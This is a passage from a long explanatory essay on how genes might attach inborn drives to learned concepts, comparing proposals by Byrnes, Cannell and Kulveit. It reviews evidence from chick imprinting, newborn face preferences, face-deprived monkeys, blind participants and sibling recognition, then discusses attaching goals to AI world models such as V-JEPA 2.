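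Byrnes attributes compassion and the desire for approval to the same circuit, but he doesn't think the two drives are strongly correlated across people. He suggests that their relative strength depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely notices a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would develop a stronger desire for approval than for other people's happiness. He infers that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal should have a stronger drive for status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. The theory is hard to test because it could fit almost any relationship between the two drives.

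A firmer consequence is that inborn social reactions can depend directly on what someone seems to feel, but not on what they see or think. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that information because it has no circuits for saxophones. It does have circuits for arousal, temperature and goosebumps.

Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, and feels good about the empathetic simulation, but he calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. Animal experiments don't yet help much. In a 2014 experiment he cites, rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He points out that a much simpler circuit could explain rats helping each other, such as one that rewards a rat for hearing a happy squeak. A more direct test would be to find the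 brainstem's face detector, trace its connections, and check whether any of the neurons they reach act as the flag.

### Cannell's proxy matching

AI researcher Jacob Cannell starts from an innate proxy, a simple inborn detector that responds to cues usually present with the thing evolution "wanted" to pick out. He calls his proposal proxy matching, and it generalises from imprinting, in which a young bird learns which object to follow. It has four stages:

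- The proxy responds to crude cues early in life, while the cortex is forming its own concepts.
- During a critical period, the brain finds the learned circuit whose activity correlates best with the proxy.
- It connects that circuit to the inborn reaction.
- The proxy gradually loses its influence, and the learned circuit takes over.

The last stage amounts to a weighted average whose weights change with age:

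$$\text{reaction} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{proxy} + \alpha \times \text{learned circuit}$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the trigger for the reaction shifts from anything that activates the proxy to the learned concept alone.

Cannell's main example is sexual attraction. He thinks recognising an attractive body involves symmetry, proportions and much else, and is too complicated for the brainstem alone. But a crude detector for symmetrical human shapes might be enough to pick out the right visual concept while that concept was still simple. The concept could then become much more sophisticated without losing its connection to attraction.

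Cannell also applies the idea to empathy. People reveal their emotions through facial expressions, tone of voice and pupil size. An observer's brainstem could have crude detectors for these signs, which would help locate the learned concepts of what others feel. In Byrnes's account, the brain gets this information by reusing a person's models of their own feelings. Cannell thinks such simulation can help, but puts more weight on the outward signs.

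The proxy for kinship is less obvious, because a brother doesn't have a distinctive smile or voice that genes could specify. Cannell suggests using the amount of cortex devoted to modelling a person. We know our families well, so this would usually be a fair guide to who is related to us. It would also make people care about anyone they know well, which Cannell considers a point in its favour.

### Choosing a concept and describing it

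Genes need far less information to choose a concept that already exists than to describe one. Suppose a person has 100,000 concepts. Picking one takes

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

so 17 yes-or-no answers are enough. Now suppose genes had to build a circuit for the same concept from scratch, and the circuit had 1,000 connections whose strengths took 8 bits each. That would be 8,000 bits, even without specifying what each connection joins. (Both the number of concepts and the size of the circuit are invented.)

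Genes can't store the 17 bits as a number because each brain might number its concepts differently, which is the original problem with addresses. Cannell agrees that pointing directly at particular neurons would take the fewest bits but would be unreliable. Proxy matching has to get that information from correlations between the proxy and the learned concepts.

A fairly bad proxy could provide enough. Suppose the proxy and the right concept are each active half the time, and they agree on 80% of occasions. Every unrelated concept agrees with the proxy on 50% of occasions, by chance. Each independent occasion then provides

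$$1 - H(0.8) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. Dividing 16.6 by 0.28 gives about 60, so the brain would need roughly 60 occasions to single out one concept from 100,000.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the other concepts as unrelated. In a baby, the concepts "mother", "mother's face" and "whoever feeds me" are active on nearly the same occasions. If two concepts are always active together, no number of occasions will separate them.

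### Kulveit's bodily signals

Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks the problem looks harder than it is because people forget what evolution had already built. Organisms without any neurons look for food, avoid danger and reproduce, so the genome had complicated circuits for controlling these behaviors long before there was a cortex. Kulveit proposes that evolution attached the newer brain to these older control systems, largely through interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body.

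In the case of hunger, older brain circuits work out whether the body needs food, and the newer brain receives the result as a sensation. It learns to predict this sensation along with everything it sees and hears. Sandwiches help predict when hunger will stop, so the brain's concept of a sandwich is connected to hunger from the start. According to predictive processing, the theory of the brain that Kulveit relies on, brains also act to make some of their predictions come true. Genes could fix the prediction "I am not hungry", which the neuroscientist Karl Friston calls a fixed prior, and the brain would then look for ways to make it true.

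For example, suppose the sensation of hunger runs from 0 to 1 and genes fix its expected value at 0. If you predict that your hunger will be 0.1 after a trip to the kitchen and 0.8 after another hour at your desk, the trip to the kitchen brings you closer to the fixed value. The genes don't need to encode anything about kitchens.

Danger works similarly. Recognising a lion affects older circuits, which release chemicals into the body. You feel the effects, and the newer brain learns that lions predict them. Kulveit's review of Turner's post prompted Turner's request for evidence. In that review, Kulveit argued that concepts like this are bound to older circuits by default, leaving little for genes to bind separately. He said anyone could check this by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, since the thought alone sets off a bodily fear response.

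Turner expected some of this to be happening, but he knew of no good evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. The example of the armed stranger shows only that thoughts can affect the body. That could also happen because people learn from experience which things are frightening, or through Byrnes's predictors.

Kulveit also said that his mechanism makes it fairly easy for genes to point to sex or love for family. Turner couldn't see how it helped with family. Hunger has its own sensation, but it is much less clear which sensation would distinguish a sister from a close friend.

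Byrnes agrees that the cortex learns to predict bodily sensations such as arousal. But he thinks it represents these predictions in the same unlabelled form as everything else, so a separate predictor has to turn them into a signal that inborn circuits can use. Which account is right may depend on the wiring. If the cortex sends its prediction back along a fixed pathway to be compared with the sensation, genes could connect an inborn circuit to that pathway. If the prediction exists only as a pattern somewhere in the cortex, the circuit needs a separate predictor like the one Byrnes describes.

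### Where their predictions differ

Byrnes's and Cannell's proposals are more similar than their terminology suggests. When the two discussed them, Byrnes said that proxy matching was very close to his own view, and he restated it as a crude detector training a predictor. However, most of Byrnes's predictors can keep learning throughout life, while Cannell expects the proxy to fall out of use. The last two rows of this table are inferences from the proposals, not experimental results.

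| | Byrnes | Cannell | Kulveit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inborn signal | Crude detectors and inborn reactions | A crude detector | Older systems that control the body |
| Link to the concept | A predictor with a fixed output | The best match in a critical period | The newer brain's predictions of bodily signals |
| Damage to the crude detector in an adult | Predictors still work, but lose a source of correction | Little effect | Little effect if the bodily signals remain |
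| Loss of bodily signals early in life | Impairs the reading of other people's feelings more than fear of spiders | Little effect on drives with visual proxies | Prevents most inborn drives from attaching to concepts |

Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about the anatomy. Both put crude visual detectors in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that helps direct the eyes. But Cannell suggested that the circuit for sexual attraction must eventually take its input from higher areas of the visual cortex, because the crude areas can't represent anything that complicated. If researchers found that the superior colliculus changed its inputs in this way as an animal matured, he would count that as good evidence that the superior colliculus is involved.

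In Byrnes's version, the superior colliculus continues to use visual information that bypasses the cortex, and a separate circuit in the amygdala learns to recognise the concept. He thinks an inborn circuit couldn't read the concept directly from the cortex, for the same reason as Turner.

Cannell accepted that the amygdala was a good candidate for the learned part, but asked why the crude detector couldn't be there too. Byrnes replied that visual signals pass through at least one stage of random mixing before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can handle this because it learns from the training signal which inputs matter. An inborn detector can't adjust itself, so it needs inputs whose meaning is known in advance.

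It is also possible that no special mechanism ties drives to concepts. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that a crude detector might identify a concept that other inborn circuits could then use, as Byrnes and Cannell propose, or it might only trigger reward. In the second case, the animal would form whatever concepts helped it get more reward. The commenter thought both probably happen, and that Turner and Pope were mainly exploring the version with reward alone. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart by watching an animal, since it would seek out the same things either way.

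### When the best match is the wrong concept

Matching picks the concept that best fits the cue, which may not be the one the cue evolved to detect. Cannell raised this problem himself with the example of a crude cat detector that labels a set of pictures, a fifth of which show cats. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures, 200 show cats, 100 show other furry animals and 700 show neither. If the detector responds to 180 of the cats and 80 of the other furry animals, its labels fit the concept "furry animal" better than "cat".

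| Learned concept | Cases it covers and the detector missed | Cases it excludes and the detector flagged | Total mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Furry animal | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The best match is "furry animal", even though the detector catches nine out of ten cats. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the detector would keep making the same mistakes.

Cannell's suggested fix uses what the cortex has learned about how images vary. The brain would look for a concept that fits the labels and stays close to the examples from the critical period. It could then reject a stuffed toy that the crude detector would have accepted, as long as those examples included no stuffed toys. This doesn't help with the furry animals in the table, because the examples already include them.

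He doesn't claim that proxy matching is completely reliable, only that it works reasonably well if an animal grows up in a normal environment. He thinks its failures, such as people being attracted to pictures of bodies or getting angry at inanimate objects, are evidence for it. Turner replied that this didn't seem to show that genes reliably locate learned concepts. He also set aside imprinting and similar examples because they begin with things an animal can sense, which he had never thought were inaccessible to genes.

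Programmers who wanted an AI to value trees could copy the method by training a predictor on the 4,096 numbers in the world model, with their green-blob detector as the training signal. If photographs of forests were common during training, the predictor would probably learn to count the photographs as trees.

It isn't clear what proxy could replace green blobs when the target is human welfare. Byrnes asked Cannell whether anyone could write code today that computes a suitable proxy, then walk around town to see what it reported. Cannell thought researchers could get one by reverse-engineering the brain's system for empathy, or by finding the part of a trained AI that models other people and using it as the proxy for the next AI. Both approaches would take further research.

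### Concepts without an obvious cue

Being cheated is harder to fit into any of the proposals. Turner said he got stuck whenever he tried to think of a proxy for it. A dishonest trader looks and sounds much like an honest one. Turner considered physiological anger as a cue but found it implausible. If anger appears only once a person has realised they were cheated, it comes too late to help them learn what cheating is.

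Byrnes's empathetic simulations offer a possible starting point. He once sketched a massively oversimplified circuit for envy, which makes you feel bad if you are unhappy and notice that somebody else is happy. This would often respond when a cheat walked off with your money. It would also respond when you lost a fair race, so on its own it couldn't pick out cheating. (Byrnes has since come to doubt that envy is a social instinct at all.)

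Another option is to build up to the concept in stages. Cannell suggests that sexual jealousy begins with attraction, which draws attention to a particular person. Inborn circuits could then combine this with signs of that person's interest in someone else, such as gaze, smiles and laughter. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* described a longer chain, in which a baby's inborn reactions to voices and eyes help it learn the concept of an agent. That concept helps it learn who belongs to its group, and eventually it has a concept of one particular person, Rita, whom it can react to as a rival.

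Each stage gives genes another chance to influence what the person learns, but it also adds a chance of error. If each of four stages independently picked the right concept 90% of the time, the whole chain would be right about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). These figures are invented, but people across the world seem to recognise cheating much more reliably than that. Either the stages are very accurate, or people learn about cheating in some way that doesn't depend on a special chain, for instance because losing things is unpleasant.

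### Representations that keep changing

A predictor that has found the right concept may later stop tracking it, because the Learning Subsystem keeps learning and the pattern of activity that represents a spider or a mother can change over the years. The same commenters raised this as a problem for Byrnes, since a predictor that stops learning after a critical period can't adjust to the change.

Later learning might weaken the linear predictor's response to spiders. Suppose the pattern for a spider is a vector of length 1, and the predictor's weights match it exactly, so the output is 1. If later learning rotates the pattern by an angle $\theta$, the output becomes $\cos\theta$, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90. As long as the crude detector still supplies a training signal, each new encounter with a spider reduces the error. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$, the error halves each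 time. If the predictor has stopped learning, the error grows as the pattern rotates further.

Byrnes replied that this might not be a problem in practice, because brains are known to forget old skills far less readily than artificial networks do. He was slightly sceptical that a brain could fix the problem directly if it did occur, since the brain would have no independent signal to correct the predictor. He considered a rule in which a predictor that is more than 95% confident trains itself to be 100% confident. He thought this rule might keep the predictor pointed at the right concept, or might make it drift until it responded to patterns in noise.

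Both outcomes are possible in the linear case, with the output as the confidence and $\eta = 1$. If the pattern rotates by 10 degrees between encounters, the outputs are 0.985, 0.955 and 0.925. The third is below the threshold, so the predictor stops updating and loses track of the pattern. If the pattern rotates by only one degree between encounters, the predictor can follow it through a full 90 degrees. But the predictor then outputs about 1.56 for anything now in the pattern's original position, compared with 1 for the right concept.

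In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a reader applied the problem to compassion. Seeing other people normally keeps correcting the connection between "she feels pain" and one's own concept of pain. If someone saw no human faces for months, even in pictures, their representation of another person's pain might change enough to break that connection. The reader noted that testing this would be very immoral.

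## Evidence from chicks, newborns and kin recognition

It would be unethical to raise children without letting them see faces to find out how their compassion develops, but researchers have run similar experiments on chicks and monkeys, and some communities have raised unrelated children together for their own reasons. These cases allow two rough tests of proxy matching and of Byrnes's predictors. The drive should attach to the wrong thing if a cue appears without its usual target, and it should fail to attach if the cue never appears. An animal with no inborn cues might pass both tests by learning from experience, so it also matters whether the animal shows a preference before it has had time to learn one.

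### Chicks that follow boxes

Chicks can walk soon after hatching and need to stay close to their mother, so they quickly imprint on her. In a laboratory, they will also imprint on a plastic cylinder or a shape on a computer monitor if they see it instead of a hen. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that 15 minutes of looking at a conspicuous object can be enough for a chick to become attached to it.

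This alone doesn't show that chicks have an inborn cue for hens, because the rule "follow whatever you see first" would have the same result. Better evidence came from damage to the IMM, a forebrain region critical for imprinting. According to the review *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, destroying the IMM was very effective at eliminating a chick's preference for a coloured box or cylinder it had imprinted on, but only partly effective if the chick had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of domestic chickens. If the whole preference were a memory stored in the IMM, the damage should have eliminated it in both cases, so something else seems to draw chicks to the fowl.

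To find out which feature of the stuffed fowl attracted chicks, researchers took it apart and showed them the pieces in various positions. The results pointed to the head and neck, and later work narrowed this to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The cue is crude and may also match the heads of other birds, and even of mammals that eat chickens. Chicks are also drawn to the walking pattern of a cat.

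Some of the early evidence was weak. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the original conclusion about the head rested mostly on indirect or negative results. For example, chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. We would expect this result if only the head matters, but also if the test was too insensitive to detect a preference.

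*Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* describes a more direct test, in which chicks of three breeds chose between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. In the first five minutes of their visual experience, the chicks as a whole preferred the intact hen (p < 0.001), and the breeds didn't differ significantly. Over the whole test, the breeds did differ, and two of the three seemed to have no preference, so a researcher who looked only at the totals would have missed their inborn preference.

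Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* that newly hatched chicks approach red things and large things. These simpler preferences may help a chick find an adult, but they probably don't explain the choice between the two hens, since scrambling a hen leaves its colours and most of its bulk intact.

The inborn preference brings a chick close to a hen, and the chick then learns to recognise that particular hen. The cue may therefore work partly by changing what the chick looks at. It still matters after learning begins. Chicks form stronger preferences for objects they would have approached anyway, and *The power of innate* notes that exposure to a less natural object does not easily reverse a preference for a natural one.

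Still, Turner's argument allows for visual cues, and these experiments don't show that a chick has a concept of its mother that it could use in planning.

### What newborn babies look at

Newborns prefer to look at faces and face-like patterns, and in studies by Goren, Johnson and their colleagues they also turned their heads to follow them. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies find no such preference between one and three months of age, but a consistent one after three and a half months. The gap may be partly a measurement problem, because babies this young vary so much in alertness that they are hard to test.

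Researchers disagree about what newborns are detecting. A face has two eyes in its wide upper part and one mouth in its narrower lower part. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* reports that newborns also look longer at triangles and trapezoids that have more features at the wide end. Newborns may prefer such patterns simply because the patterns are easy to process. Another explanation, which *Face Processing in Early Development* reviews, is that the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive, so patterns with more elements at the top attract more attention.

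Neither explanation requires an inborn template for faces, but both are largely compatible with an innate proxy. A baby probably sees far more faces than trapezoids with dots at the wide end, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns would pick out faces most of the time. It would also sometimes pick out top-heavy patterns that aren't faces, as expected of a crude proxy. It is harder to tell whether the preference helps the brain learn about faces or is a side effect of how newborn eyes work, with no influence on what the baby learns later.

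Brain recordings haven't settled this. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that scalp electrodes picked up a response to face-like patterns in babies one to four days old. The response seemed to come partly from the cortex, although this method locates activity only roughly. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, a brain-scanning study, even the youngest infants had a detectable response to faces in about the same place as adults, but they had already seen many faces. To separate inborn responses from learned ones, researchers would have to raise subjects without letting them see faces.

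### Monkeys that never saw a face

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see faces. People wearing welders' masks hand-reared them behind a curtain, where the monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. To limit the harm from isolation, the handlers played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The researchers then scanned the monkeys' brains while they looked at pictures, and compared the scans with those of four monkeys raised normally.

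Monkeys normally develop face patches, small areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants that had seen plenty of faces and found that the patches emerged gradually. All of Arcaro's normally raised monkeys had them by the time they were 200 days old. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face responses, both in the usual places and elsewhere.

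Arcaro and colleagues checked whether face responses were consistent by comparing scans of the same monkey from different days. They left out the spots that responded more to objects than to faces and measured how similar the remaining pattern was between sessions. The average correlation was 0.72 in the normally raised monkeys and 0.02 in the face-deprived ones, whose few face responses moved around between sessions as if they were noise.

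The same three monkeys had good patches for hands, bodies and scenes, in roughly the usual places. Their hand patches were on average larger than normal, at 311 cubic millimetres against 202, and they had seen their own hands and their handlers' gloved ones every day. These patches make it unlikely that isolation had damaged their visual development in general. Three monkeys is a small sample, but the difference was large and appeared in all of them. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, later exposure to faces never made their face regions as strong as normal.

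The researchers also found that the normally raised monkeys preferred looking at faces even before they had face patches, while the deprived monkeys had no such preference. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that looking at faces isn't innate. In their view, monkeys learn that faces matter, look at them more, and develop face patches as a result. The patches form in predictable places because the visual system already has a map of the visual field at birth, and monkeys look at faces with the centre of their gaze. *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone, 2019) argues more broadly that faces need no developmental programme of their own.

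This is the strongest evidence here against an inborn face cue, but it conflicts with the results from human newborns. Monkeys and people may differ, or monkeys may have an early preference that fades if they never see a face, which would fit the dip in human babies at one to three months. In that case, a test on older monkeys would miss it.

*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes an earlier experiment by Sugita in which face-deprived monkeys could still categorise faces and tell them apart. The paper also reports that an artificial network trained without any faces developed a face module. An animal may therefore learn to represent faces reasonably well just from seeing other objects. If so, an inborn cue would be more useful for making faces matter to the animal than for helping it form the concept.

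### Face areas in people born blind

If the location of face patches depends on where a monkey looks, people born blind shouldn't have face areas in the usual place. Turner makes a similar assumption in the argument from blindness, that blind people's concept of a person is somewhere else in the brain.

Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* by scanning people's brains while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports that 15 participants had been blind from birth and 15 could see. In the blind participants, touching faces activated the lateral fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that contains the best-known face area in sighted people. The pattern was similar in both groups.

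An earlier study by another team, *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), found something similar with sounds. Fourteen people born blind listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Twenty sighted people heard the sounds and also saw pictures from the same categories. Patterns of brain activity in the blind group predicted which category a sighted person was looking at. The findings held for a subgroup who had been born without eyes and had never perceived light.

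The sound of laughter can make you think of a person, so the region's activity in these experiments could come from that thought rather than from information about the shape of a face. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, tested shape more directly with a device that turns simple drawings into sounds. Their participants learned to distinguish faces from houses with it, and the sounds for faces activated the face area on the left side of the brain. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* reports a similar result in blind adults. But a participant who recognises the sound for a face also knows that it is a face, so higher brain areas might still be driving the response.

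Whichever explanation is right, these results seriously weaken Turner's premise. At the scale a scanner can measure, this part of the brain's layout doesn't depend on sight, so a circuit that checks the usual place could work in blind people too. That makes their concern for others much weaker evidence about whether such a circuit exists. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that the location depends on long-range connections to other parts of the brain, which genes could plausibly lay down. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher on the project, told MIT News that sight probably still plays a role in people who can see.

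The scans don't show which neurons in the region respond to faces in any particular person, so the results don't identify an exact location that genes could specify. But one of Byrnes's predictors would only need connections to that region and a training signal, and could learn which neurons respond to faces.

The results from blind participants and face-deprived monkeys may conflict less than they appear to. Blind people can learn about faces by touch and about people by voice, and the experiments tested them through those senses. Arcaro's monkeys were tested with pictures of faces, which they had never seen before. Perhaps a face area needs experience of faces, but the experience can come through any sense. Arcaro's explanation of the area's location still has a problem, because people born without eyes have no centre of gaze. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral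 occipito-temporal cortex* reviews other explanations that start from visual features such as curvature, and these have the same problem.

### How people recognise siblings

No distinctive look or voice identifies a sibling, but a genetically specified mechanism could rely on circumstances instead. In 2007 the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides examined two possible cues: how long you lived with another child while growing up, and whether you saw your mother caring for that child as a newborn. Among undergraduates, seeing this care was the strongest cue to who counted as a sibling, according to a summary in *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood*.

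Only the older of two siblings can use that cue, because the younger one wasn't alive when the older one was a newborn. The younger child would have to depend more on shared residence. Both cues normally point to real siblings, so the useful cases are the exceptions.

The Westermarck hypothesis predicts that children who grow up together will later feel indifferent or averse to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. Joseph Shepher studied marriages in Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where children grew up in peer groups. He concluded that living together before age six produces the aversion. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* explains that he based this age on 14 marriages between members of the same peer group. Eight of these couples had been in the same group only after age six, but the other six had been together earlier. Twelve of the 14 had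 been together only after age three, so the same data would support a cutoff at three.

Arthur Wolf also favoured the first three years. He studied "minor marriages", in which a family adopted a girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Women adopted when older tended to have more children, which could mean they were less averse to their husbands. Unhappy arranged marriages might produce fewer children for many reasons, but most wouldn't explain why the age at adoption mattered. However, girls adopted very young could have differed in some other way, such as their health or how the family treated them.

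Blended families also make it possible to separate the cue of living together from the fact of genetic relatedness. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did. It also describes physical cues that seem to work without shared residence. Some rodents treat relatives differently from non-relatives even when they grew up apart, and people can recognise relatives by appearance more often than chance.

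Not every test has supported shared residence as a cue. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* measured women's reactions to stories about incest. Living longer with a sister had a greater effect on a woman's disgust and moral judgement, but living with a brother had no such effect. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, which is mainly about avoiding sex with brothers. The article suggests that women may have empathised more with a sister in the story, but reports that the sample was too small for further analysis.

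Despite these problems, sibling aversion may be the best evidence for an inborn drive that attaches to a learned concept. The aversion is to a particular person, and it can still affect whom someone marries many years after the cue is gone. A detector that only responded to the sight of a child in the house couldn't do this. The aversion could also come from families teaching children who their siblings are and that incest is wrong, but this explanation works less well for unrelated children raised together in a kibbutz.

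Cannell's proxy for kinship, the amount of cortex devoted to modelling a person, would explain why shared residence matters, but not why seeing a mother care for a newborn should be an even stronger cue. To use that cue, a child must already recognise its mother and understand roughly what she is doing, so the cue depends on learned concepts. If the finding is right, it is some evidence that drives attach to concepts in stages.

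### A program that learns to recognise hands

None of these studies shows the whole process from cue to concept, but a computer model comes closer. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a program that learns from unlabelled video to recognise hands, and then where people are looking. Its inborn cue, which is defined without reference to hands, is a "mover" event, in which a moving part of the image touches something stationary and makes it move or change.

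Most of the details are in Harari's doctoral thesis, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2012). The program divides each video frame into square cells. If motion enters a cell and then leaves, and the cell looks different afterwards, the program records a mover event. For example, a hand might enter a cell that contains a toy bear and leave with the bear, so the cell now shows only the table.

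In about 15 minutes of video, the cue caught 116 of the 128 times that someone picked up or put down an object, but it also produced 124 false alarms, many of which were other parts of the person's body. The program then followed each moving object for up to two seconds to collect more pictures of it.

Harari compared this cue with several others that a visual system might use to find hands. For each method, the table shows how many of the selected image patches contained hands.

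| Cue | Patches that were hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Points that change sharply in both space and time | 38.1% |
| Fastest motion | 16.8% |
| Patches typical of pictures of people | 1.76% |
| Regions that stand out from their surroundings | 0.48% |
| Anything that looks like an object | 0.2% |

A detector trained on the mover patches found only 2% of the hands at a setting where 97% of its detections were correct, because it recognised only hands that were grasping things. The program then learned where hands usually are relative to faces and other body parts. This let it find hands in unfamiliar shapes as long as the arm was in a familiar position. It learned new hand shapes from these examples, which helped it learn new arm positions. After three rounds, its detections covered 81% of the area where hands appeared in the videos, up from 22%. It performed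 almost as well as a detector trained on hands that people had labelled.

To test whether babies might instead learn about hands by watching their own, Harari trained a detector on video taken from beside a person's head. The detector was right less than 5% of the time on other people's hands as they handled objects. Babies look longest at hands that are handling objects, which fits the mover cue better.

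The program then used mover events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so the program went back 0.4 seconds from the middle of each event, found the person's face, and recorded the direction from the face to the object. To judge where a new person was looking, it averaged the directions for the ten most similar stored faces. Harari trained it on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each of the eight. Its estimates were within 20 degrees of the right direction 71% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing. Two people who saw the same low-resolution pictures scored 70% and 81%.

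This shows that a crude cue, even one that is often wrong, can be enough to learn a useful concept. Context can also add cases that the cue would have missed, which helps when the best match is the wrong concept. But the model had advantages that a baby might not have. Harari gave the program a ready-made face detector, and the camera never moved. For hands, he also tried to minimise shadows and reflections. Babies may also not use the method that worked in the program. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that babies' skill at following gaze differs between horizontal and vertical directions, as an earlier robot model had predicted. The paper suggests that simple learning from structured experience may be enough.

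Having one concept may make the next easier to learn. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained networks to predict whether an actor would move left or right. People and animals in the images followed an object they had approached before, while inanimate actors such as suitcases repeated their old path. With 320 training examples, a network that also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" reached perfect accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while a network without the labels reached only about 80% after 1,000 passes. A large advantage isn't surprising, because behaviour in this task depended entirely on the label. The experimenters supplied the labels, whereas a baby would need some cue, perhaps self-propelled motion, to learn which things are animate.

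### Which concepts have a known cue

The evidence for inborn cues is good for a chick's mother and reasonable for human faces and siblings. For hands and gaze, one cue works in a program and fits what babies look at. No comparable cue is known for fairness or death. Children may learn these concepts without a cue, or build them from simpler concepts that have cues, as they may do with siblings.

The lack of a known cue is only weak evidence that none exists. Experimenters can put a mask on a handler or a hen's head on a box, but controlling everything a child learns about death is much harder. The list of documented cues will therefore be biased towards things that animals can see, hear or touch, even if genes can also specify more abstract concepts.

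## Finding a concept after training and attaching a goal to it

AI designers can train a world model, stop, look inside and only then choose the goal. Evolution has no similar way to look at what an animal has learned halfway through its life and attach a drive to one of its concepts. With this approach, the programmers in the park would no longer have to write `g` in advance, because they could show the finished network thousands of pictures of trees and see how its 4,096 numbers respond.

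Developers could attach the goal in at least four ways. They could give the planner a picture of the outcome they want, train a small function to read the concept from the network's activity, connect the network's own planning process to the concept, or describe the goal in words and have a language model judge the results.

### Giving the planner a picture

Designers can specify the goal with a picture, without finding the concept in the model. They encode an image of the outcome, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result has a similar encoding.

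In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) controlled robot arms this way. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the system predict the encoding of those parts. Because it predicts encodings instead of pixels, the model can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how an action will change the encoding. They used no labels for the task, the reward or whether the robot had succeeded.

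To set a goal, the researchers supply a photograph of the result they want. Let $z_k$ be the encoding of the current camera frame, $s_k$ the position of the arm and its gripper, $z_g$ the encoding of the photograph and $P$ the learned predictor. The planner looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The bars mean that we add up the absolute differences between the two encodings' corresponding entries. An encoding has $16 \times 16 \times 1{,}408$ entries, or 360,448 numbers, and we don't need to know what any of them represents. In one set of tests, the planner sampled 800 actions, kept the best, sampled new ones near them and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm then made one move, the camera took a new frame and the planning started again.

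The researchers tested the system in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
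| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system with no task-specific training, but people did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The researchers also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked well.

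A picture is a crude pointer because it contains much more than the goal. Suppose an encoding had only two entries, the number of trees and the brightness of the scene, and the goal photograph encodes as (10, 5). A plan that saves all ten trees but finishes at dusk might give (10, 1), which is 4 away from the goal. A plan that loses two trees and finishes at noon might give (8, 5), which is 2 away, so the planner would choose the plan that loses two trees.

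The goal also still describes what a camera would record. V-JEPA 2's robot version encodes each frame separately, so a large photograph of a forest placed in front of the lens might match the goal image very well. An ordinary photograph also can't show whether there are beetles under the bark.

### LeCun's hardwired cost

V-JEPA 2 builds on a design that Yann LeCun, one of its co-authors, published in 2022. In it, an agent uses a learned world model to look for actions with a low predicted cost. Programmers write part of the cost by hand, and training never changes that part, which plays the role of pain and hunger in animals. A separate "critic" learns to predict this hardwired cost further into the future.

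The hardwired part takes the learned model's state as input. This is manageable for something like battery charge, which the programmers can feed in through a known channel. For trees, they would again need the missing function `g`.

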